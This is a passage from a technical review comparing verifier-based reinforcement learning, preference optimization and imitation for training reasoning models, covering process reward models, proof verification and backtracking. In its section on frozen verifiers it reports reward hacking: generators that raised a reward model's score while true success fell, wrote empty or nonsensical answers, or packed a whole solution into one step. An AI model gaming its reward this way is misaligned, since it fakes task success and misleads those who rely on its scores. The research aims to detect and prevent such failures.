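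Ignoring constants and logarithms, when H = n = 10,000, the verifier-free learner loses 100 points and the verifier-based learner loses 1. When H = n = 40,000, the losses are 200 and 1. The gap grows like √H as the budget H and the amount of data n grow together.

Part of that growth occurs because a larger budget also raises the maximum reward. As shares of the maximum, the losses are of order 1/√n and 1/n, or 1% and 0.01% in the smaller example and 0.5% and 0.0025% in the larger one. Setlur and colleagues argue that the gap in points still matters. At large budgets, the best nearby expert can keep improving only by solving new problems, so a learner that stays within a constant number of points of that expert must solve new problems too.

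Their verifier-based algorithm needs no live expert:

1. Sample one trace from the base model for each of n problems, and collect a score for each trace.
2. Keep every candidate reward function that fits these scores closely.
3. Choose the policy with the best guaranteed reward, meaning the highest expected reward under whichever surviving function is least favourable to it.

The annotator scores one fixed batch and never sees what the improved policy writes. The advantage over cloning therefore comes from scores on the base model's good and bad attempts, not from adaptive questions. This separation differs from the one for verifiers, where both learners receive verdicts.

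### Tests on models from 3B to 32B

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with GPT-2 XL, a small, older language model. A response was correct if it contained a hidden five-token sequence that depended on the problem. With 1,024 training problems, SFT fell further behind the expert as the token budget grew, while reinforcement learning against a trained verifier nearly matched the expert until the budget was very large. When they made the base model less heterogeneous, SFT overtook reinforcement learning, mainly because the verifier became less accurate.

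The larger experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Token budgets ran from 512 to 8,192, and training sets from 4,096 to 65,536 samples. Each SFT trace contained a random number of wrong solutions followed by a correct one, to teach the model to keep revising. The verifier-based method was *best-of-N*, in which the base model writes N solutions and a trained verifier picks one.

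With 16,384 training samples, best-of-N used test-time compute eight times as efficiently as SFT. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it used training data six times as efficiently. SFT did better on the problems where the base model's traces varied least. The anti-concentration condition looked plausible, since about a quarter of the correct traces beat the average by the margin required for κ = 0.5.

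The 32-billion-parameter test involved s1, a model other researchers had distilled from a Gemini reasoning model. Best-of-N with short solutions beat s1 at equal test-time compute on MATH500 and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

These larger tests give limited evidence about training the generator, because best-of-N leaves it unchanged and uses the verifier in deployment, much as the system of Balcan and colleagues does. The tests show that a verifier is a good use of data and compute, but only the GPT-2 XL experiment compares two trained generators.

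### Why reinforcement learning should add nothing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that start from the same human preference data, which consist of pairs of completions for the same prompt and a label for the better one. The offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the generator directly to the pairs. The online method fits a reward model to the pairs, uses it to rank new completions from the generator, and trains the generator on those rankings.

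Humans give no new feedback during online training. The reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the original pairs, so its rankings cannot add any. A language model also normally can't delete a token once it has written it, so the usual argument for interaction, that a learner can practise recovering from mistakes, doesn't obviously apply either.

Under idealized conditions, the two methods give exactly the same generator. Both assume that people prefer completion a to completion b with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the reward. The argument has three steps, and it omits the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

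1. The offline method sets r(a) = log π(a), where π(a) is the generator's probability of writing a. It picks the generator π that makes the recorded preferences most likely.
2. The online method picks the r that makes the same preferences most likely. It then looks for the generator with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for varied output. The solution gives each completion a probability proportional to e^(r(a)).
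3. If the available reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities of the available generators, the best r is log π for the generator from step 1. Then e^(r(a)) = π(a), and reinforcement learning returns that same generator.

Suppose a prompt has two possible completions and people prefer the first 75% of the time. The offline method gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The online method finds rewards of log 0.75 and log 0.25, then converts them into the same probabilities.

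In practice the online method does better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize posts, using the same preference data, starting checkpoint and loss function for both methods. For each prompt, the online method sampled 25 completions and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new training pair. The table, from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o rated above human-written ones.

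| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

### When checking is simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good checking rule can be simpler than a good generator, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. In a maze, a checker only has to test whether a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but a generator needs the right direction in every cell. Online training first finds a simple reward function and then computes a generator that does well under it. It therefore searches only the generators that are optimal for simple reward functions, while the offline method searches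 all generators.

This is compatible with the argument about information. Reinforcement learning adds no data, but it narrows the search in a way that would be hard to impose directly.

Several experiments tested rival explanations for the advantage of online training. Nearly tripling the online training set by adding prompts hardly changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier. Online training still improved on offline DPO when all the preference data came from a single model, so more varied data for the reward model is not the whole explanation. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 6.9 billion at choosing among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter generator, which suggests that judging summaries takes a simpler function than writing them.

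More demanding tests removed the difference in difficulty between checking and generating. For two-word summaries, where there is almost nothing to plan, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model cannot see. A checker would need the reference to predict this score, and a generator that had the reference could copy it. Online training gave no benefit in this test, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO.

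Both results fit the hypothesis, though two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in more ways than planning difficulty. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough data, but nobody has confirmed this. In the earlier preprint, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew, whereas the table above gives about 6 points for the same kind of comparison. Swamy and colleagues suggest that closing the gap in summarization would take far more data than is available.

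This is in some tension with the earlier finding that answering can be easier to learn than checking. But that finding concerned verifiers that must never accept a wrong solution from any source. A reward model for training only has to rank the completions its generator is likely to write, and it can make some mistakes. Setlur and colleagues also get their separation without assuming that checking is easier to learn.

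### Learning a critic from expert answers

If the benefit comes from training on the model's own attempts with a learned checker, it may be possible to get the checker from demonstrations too. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, did this with a method called RARO. The data are questions with expert answers, and no expert ever judges the model's output. A single language model plays two roles, a *policy* that answers questions and a *critic* that compares answers. Training repeats these steps:

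1. The policy writes its own reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer. It names the one it takes to be the expert's, or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 point for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 point if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. A tie gives each of them part of a point.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both tasks. The critic also practises on stored answers from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget old mistakes.

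A good policy will often match the expert. Without the option to declare a tie, the critic would then have to guess between equally good answers, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise.

RARO keeps the on-policy part of interactive learning. The policy gets feedback on its own attempts, and the critic adapts as those attempts change. However, the expert demonstrations are a fixed dataset. The critic is trained to identify which answer the expert wrote, which is only a proxy for whether an answer is correct. If the policy finds a correct answer that differs from the expert's, the critic still gets full reward for picking the expert's.

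Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems, and in the third task the model writes poems, which GPT-5 compares with expert ones. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with a limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens. The baselines were:

- SFT on the expert answers.
- Rationalization, which is SFT after the base model has written an explanation for each expert answer.
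- Iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own.
- RL-Logit, which rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the model itself.
- RLVR with a true verifier, as an upper reference point where one exists.

The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath, and the win rate against expert poems, all in percent.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
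|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Rationalization | 12.5 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | no verifier |

RARO closed about four fifths of the gap between SFT and RLVR on Countdown, but remained roughly 9 points behind RLVR on DeepMath at both model sizes shown. This would fit a learned critic working best where answers are easy to check. Checking whether a Countdown expression equals 24 takes only arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem.

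RARO also benefited from longer reasoning. Its Countdown accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7%. But it depends on several components. On DeepMath with the smallest model, removing the stored answers lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, which is no better than SFT, and removing the tie option lowered it to 38.6%.

Cai and colleagues controlled the comparison between SFT and RLVR well, matching the data splits and, where possible, the other training settings. But they trained the SFT model on expert answers without expert reasoning. Its poor results on DeepMath show that answers alone are weak demonstrations, and full worked solutions might do much better.

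### Fixed traces, teacher feedback and verified rewards

*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) includes a comparison that does use full traces. The task is visual reasoning, and the model, Qwen3-8B, writes programs to answer questions about images. One version trained by reinforcement learning on a verifier's scores. The other trained by SFT on outputs from that reinforcement learning run, keeping only those that scored at least 0.7. The results, in percent, were:

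| Benchmark | SFT on filtered traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| RoboSpatial | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| CountBenchQA | 74.5 | 75.9 |

Reinforcement learning scored 5 to 6 points higher than SFT on the two benchmarks that need more reasoning, but its advantage on counting was small. Both versions used the same verifier, so access to it cannot explain the difference. SFT trains only on the successful attempts in a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning also uses low-scoring attempts and draws new samples as the model changes.

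Demonstrations can work better than verifier feedback when they come from a much stronger model. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) cites several earlier works in which distilling a large reasoning model's traces into a small model took less compute and was more effective than running reinforcement learning on the small model. A likely reason is that a weak model rarely solves hard problems, so in most groups of attempts every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from them.

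This is consistent with the theorem of Setlur and colleagues, which requires the expert to be statistically close to the base model. A far stronger teacher can demonstrate solutions that the base model would almost never produce. The demonstrations in these cases also depend on verification, because the teacher learned by reinforcement learning on checkable answers and developers usually discard the traces whose final answers are wrong.

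In on-policy distillation, a strong teacher gives feedback on the student's own attempts. For a trace of 1,000 tokens, RLVR gives the student one score, while a teacher gives it 1,000 sets of next-token probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on-policy self-distillation, in which a version of the model acts as its own teacher, matches reinforcement learning with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute. This range is best treated as rough, since it comes from a survey of a young field.

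Teacher feedback has its own weakness, since the teacher can be wrong. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* that the teacher's probabilities are not tied to whether the answer is correct. They also found that simply adding a verifier's reward to the training objective does not fix this, because the reward never changes the teacher's probabilities. Their method adjusts the student's target according to how much the teacher and the verifier agree. Across two teacher-student pairs and eight mathematics benchmarks, students trained this way learned faster than with ordinary on-policy distillation and ended with better results. A teacher's token-by-token feedback and a verifier's judgment of the answer therefore seem to carry different information, and a student can use both.

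### Right answers with uninformative reasoning

Accuracy is not the only thing that matters if another model is going to check the steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined what happens to the traces when the reward depends only on the final answer. They used two measures:

- *Causal importance* measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. One cuts the reasoning off after each token and compares the model's probability for its final answer with the probability after the full trace. A value near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason.
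- *Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning points to an answer by itself. After removing the answer from the trace, one asks a second model for an answer, with and without the original question, and checks whether the two agree.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning gave similar or better accuracy. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A step-by-step verifier would be of little use on many of these traces, because the steps are too vague to check or don't affect the answer.

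A small amount of SFT on high-quality traces before RLVR substantially raised both measures, and both kept rising during RLVR. Expert solutions can therefore teach a model to write checkable steps even where verifier feedback is better at raising accuracy. Yu and colleagues also improved the reasoning without expert traces, at the same accuracy, by adding the two measures to the reward.

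## Training the verifier: where its examples should come from

Developers of language models usually train a process reward model (PRM), their name for a learned step-by-step verifier, on a fixed collection of labelled traces and then freeze it. The frozen PRM then judges traces that its own scores helped shape. The cloned verifier in the theorem of Balcan and colleagues is in a similar position, and it fails because it has no labels for the steps that its own errors lead to. Many PRM labels also don't measure whether a step is correct, a problem the theorem doesn't cover.

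### What a step label measures

A PRM reads a problem and a prefix and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, for the last step. Developers can use the scores to choose among finished solutions, decide which partial solutions a generator should continue, or reward the generator during training.

The most direct way to get labels is to have people mark each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) did this and produced a dataset called PRM800K. Human marking is expensive, so many developers use *Monte Carlo estimation* instead. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the known final answer. A stronger language model can also read the solution and judge each step.

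Monte Carlo estimation measures how likely a model is to reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution to √(y − 1) = 4 contains the wrong step y − 1 = 8. A good model may later correct the error and reach y = 17, so the wrong step gets credit. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations per step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. Under this rule, a wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labelled correct. A correct step on a hard problem, from which the model succeeds 20% of the time, has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of being labelled wrong.

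The theorem assumes verdicts on local correctness, meaning whether a step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. These verdicts don't depend on which model continues the solution. A Monte Carlo label instead estimates a particular model's chance of success from that step, so it can go out of date when the generator changes.

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from each source and tested them on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The table gives percentages for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the benchmark's four problem sets. The last column gives the average F1 over all four sets, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and correct solutions.

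| Source of labels | Training samples | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd, a public dataset) | 440,000 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Human marking (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd accepts nearly every correct solution but locates the first error in only 4% of faulty ones, so most of its failures are probably soundness errors. The PRM trained on the newer Monte Carlo data rejects almost half of the correct solutions, perhaps because many correct steps on hard problems were labeled "wrong" when all eight continuations failed. Human labels did best with the least data, although PRM800K also differs from the other datasets in its problems and solutions.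 The comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the model judge is better controlled because both used the same 860,000 samples.

The ranking changed when the PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions. The newer Monte Carlo labels gave the highest average accuracy of any PRM, 65.9%, compared with 64.9% for human labels. None of the PRMs beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. This test checks only final answers, which can be right even when some steps are wrong. Among the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a faulty step in 51.8%, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. A PRM that correctly rejects such solutions may lose points on this test.

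Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only the solutions for which Monte Carlo estimation and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, and the PRM trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) again reports a very low F1 on *ProcessBench* for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels.

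### What a frozen verifier meets in use

A PRM's scores can change the traces it later has to judge. During search, a low score makes the generator try something else on the same problem, and its next attempt may depend on that score. During reinforcement learning, the scores change the generator itself, which changes the traces it produces on every later problem. The theorem covers only a fixed generator, so it applies most directly to search. But in both cases the PRM's errors affect which traces it scores next, and a fixed training set may contain no similar traces.

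Even without this feedback, many PRMs do badly on unfamiliar traces. Zheng and colleagues found that Skywork-PRM-7B, a public PRM, had an F1 of 70.8 on GSM8K but 21.0 on Omni-MATH. They also trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, and its F1 fell less, from 68.2 to 44.3. They suggest that Monte Carlo labels depend heavily on the model that generated the solutions and so transfer poorly to the twelve generators in the benchmark. These figures show the effect of harder problems and different generators, but not of changes caused by a PRM's own verdicts.

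*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates two sources of error in PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. Let r be the PRM's score for a prefix, q₁ the chance of success if the model used for labelling continues, and q₂ the chance if the model in use continues. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the PRM gives a score of 0.8, but the labelling model would succeed 60% of the time and the current model 50%. The total error is 0.3, of which 0.2 is the PRM's prediction error and 0.1 comes from the change of model. More training data from the labelling model can reduce the prediction error but not the error from the change of model. In experiments with a vision-language model, a PRM's overestimates were larger on problems unlike those in its training set. A verifier of local correctness isn't affected by the change of model, since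 the right verdict doesn't depend on which model continues, but it can still make larger prediction errors on unfamiliar steps.

Training a generator against a frozen PRM can be worse than using the PRM for search, because training favours whatever the PRM wrongly accepts. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent trained with rewards from a PRM that had itself been trained on 10,000 rollouts, or recorded attempts. The PRM's reward on validation data kept rising during the agent's training, while the agent's true success rate peaked and then fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. When the generator can't yet solve a problem, every high-scoring attempt is a soundness error, and training makes such attempts more likely.

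The PRM's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate afterwards. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found reward hacking with both a PRM trained on step labels and one trained without them, though it appeared much later with the unsupervised PRM. Some generators learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM scored highly. In another experiment with a differently trained PRM, these responses disappeared, but the generator began to put its entire solution into one long step, so the PRM could no longer judge the parts of the solution separately.

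The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to test PRMs while a generator is training against them, and usually to limit the PRMs' scores or combine them with a check of the outcome. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) also argues for evaluating PRMs by their effect on the generators they train.

One could also keep updating the PRM on the generator's latest traces, but this can backfire. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple updates during reinforcement learning reduced a reward model's accuracy almost to chance, and the generator ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Updates with a balancing scheme did better than the frozen model. With a 0.6-billion-parameter generator, adding the scheme raised the average score from 15.4 to 16.7. On-policy cases are therefore not enough by themselves,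 because the result also depends on how the learner uses them. At each iteration, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) first updates the reward model on the data that have human feedback, then uses the updated model to score the rest.

### Labelling the solutions that fool the verifier

Lightman and colleagues had already used a partly interactive method in 2023. For much of PRM800K, they had people label *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current PRM scored highly even though their final answers were wrong. They also retrained the PRM several times as labels came in. A wrong final answer means the solution contains a mistake, so a high score is probably a soundness error. The method finds these errors with little effort, but it misses flawed steps that lead to a right answer, and it isn't designed to find correct steps that the PRM rejects.

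*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to proofs, where there may be no final answer to check. It alternates between training a verifier and training a proof generator. To start, a language model wrote candidate solutions to 17,503 competition problems that required proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to proofs that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those that were sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those that were fundamentally flawed.

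The verifier writes an analysis of a proof, lists any problems it finds and gives a score. If its score is s′ and the expert's is s, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the answer is in the required format. If an expert gives a proof 0.5 for a missing case, the verifier can still earn full reward by giving it 0.5 for an error that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a *meta-verifier* on those ratings to check whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier, without changing the accuracy of the scores.

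The generator then trains with the verifier's score as its reward. It also has to assess its own proof, because before this training it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The proof counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator still receives 0.24 for also scoring it 0 and correctly explaining why, but nothing if it gives the proof a perfect score.

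As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws the current verifier may miss. The verifier's next round of training needs these proofs, but they have to be labeled first. At first, human experts labeled them with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. Shao and colleagues later automated the labeling.

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
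3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a genuine problem, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. In all other cases, the proof goes to a human expert or out of the dataset.

The method works because it is easier to confirm a reported error than to find one, and because repeated attempts find more errors. If each analysis independently has a 0.2 probability of finding a particular flaw, the probability that 16 analyses all miss it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. But if the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of flaw at all, more analyses won't help, and the flawed proof gets a label of 1. Automated labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

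For the hardest problems, the finished model began with a pool of 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then used the flaws reported in those analyses to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four problems plus part of another at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

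These results show that a learned verifier can be good enough to guide a search for difficult proofs. For fully solved problems, the winning proofs passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model could usually identify the real gaps in its own work. But the results come from the complete system, using a great deal of computation, so they don't show how much retraining the verifier contributed.

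DeepSeekMath-V2 resembles the interactive protocol of Balcan and colleagues in the most important respect. The verifier's scores shape the generator, and the proofs that result become the verifier's new training examples. The differences are large enough that the theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over:

- The verifier scores whole proofs, whereas the theorem is about verdicts on single steps.
- New labels arrive in rounds, as in DAgger. In the protocol, the verifier can change after every practice problem.
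- The generator changes between rounds, while the theorem keeps it fixed.
- The verifier and meta-verifier supply the later labels themselves, so the "expert" can share the learner's blind spots.
- The dataset may leave out proofs on which the automated checks disagree, and these are likely to be the difficult ones.

### Limiting the damage by backtracking

Better training examples reduce a verifier's errors, but a developer can also change how the generator uses an imperfect verifier. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a generator that can go back and delete steps, unlike the system of Balcan and colleagues. The paper's verifier is the Monte Carlo kind, because it estimates a prefix's value, which is the chance that the base model will finish the prefix successfully.

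If the estimates were perfect, the generator could choose each next step with probability proportional to the base model's probability for the step times the value of the resulting prefix. It would then produce only correct responses, in the same proportions as the base model. With imperfect estimates, small errors add up over many steps. Suppose the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, a response is correct if it contains no *c*, and the verifier overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%. The generator should choose *a* with probability 50%, but it chooses it with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. In a response of 10,000 letters, the expected number of *a*'s is 5,238 instead of 5,000, a shift of nearly five standard deviations. Every response is still correct, but almost none are typical of the right distribution.

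Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, moves through a tree of prefixes. Half the time it stays where it is, a technical device to make the process converge. Otherwise, it either adds a step or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the base model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the new prefix. The weight for deleting the last step is the estimated value of the current prefix.

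The algorithm therefore gives more weight to moving to an overrated prefix, but also more weight to going back from it. These errors cancel, assuming that a reliable final check scores complete responses.

1. Give each link between a prefix and a one-step extension a weight, equal to the base model's probability of writing the extended prefix times the estimated value of that prefix.
2. At any prefix, VGB chooses among the links that meet there in proportion to their weights.
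3. In the long run, a random walk of this kind visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the links that meet there.
4. A complete response has only one link, back to the prefix before its last step. The weight of this link is the base model's probability for the response times its score on the final check. VGB therefore visits complete responses in exactly the right proportions, whatever the errors in the intermediate estimates.

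Those errors still affect how long VGB takes. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, VGB needs on the order of H³ moves to produce a response of H steps, and a modified version needs about H². Ignoring constants and logarithms, a 100-step response takes about a million moves with VGB and 10,000 with the modified version, while a generator that only goes forward makes 100 choices. If the estimates are accurate only on average and there is no reliable final check, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that VGB gives most of the responses it should produce a probability not far below the correct one.

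The experiments were small. On a task with balanced brackets, VGB achieved a better combination of accuracy and variety than the standard methods tested. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python code, the error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 without backtracking. The two methods were about equal on the other measures.

Backtracking addresses a different weakness from the one in the theorem about recordings. VGB's main guarantee doesn't apply if a verifier gives a value of zero to a prefix that can still succeed, or a positive value to one that can't, because neither estimate is within a constant factor of the true value. A verifier that answers only YES or NO makes these errors. VGB also relies on the final check to reject wrong answers, so a developer still needs a trustworthy judge of complete responses.

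### Who can play the expert

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language against fixed logical rules. It almost never accepts an invalid formal step, and it can answer millions of queries. But most reasoning traces are in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them first. If the translation of a correct step fails, the step gets a NO, which is a completeness error. If the translation changes the problem, the proof assistant may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. It also checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it makes progress. Balcan and colleagues note that formal verification doesn't extend directly to many areas where people use language models.

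Software tests are another easy source of verdicts, usually on a whole program. They accept wrong code if they don't cover the case where it fails, and they reject correct code if they check for details the task never specified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but these roughly 82 problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

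An expert like this violates the assumption that the expert never errs, and may also violate realizability. If some verifier in the learner's class agrees with the faulty tests, the theorem still holds, but the learner learns to predict whether code passes those tests instead of whether it is correct.

Faulty rejections also make a generator look weaker than it is, because α-goodness depends on the expert's verdicts. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, but the tests accept only one in thirty of those. Measured by the tests, α is 0.01, and the probability that 20 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Faulty rejections waste attempts, but they don't teach the verifier to accept bad code. An expert that accepts wrong code is more dangerous, because the verifier will learn to accept it too, and any generator trained on the verifier's scores will learn to produce it.

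Human judges can assess reasoning in ordinary language, but they disagree on hard cases. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, tested them, and gave them reference solutions. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, compared with 66.7% for GSM8K. An interactive learner would need labels for the disputed cases too, because the generator will keep producing them. Agreed verdicts can also be wrong. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems, the annotators agreed that every step was correct although the final answer was wrong.
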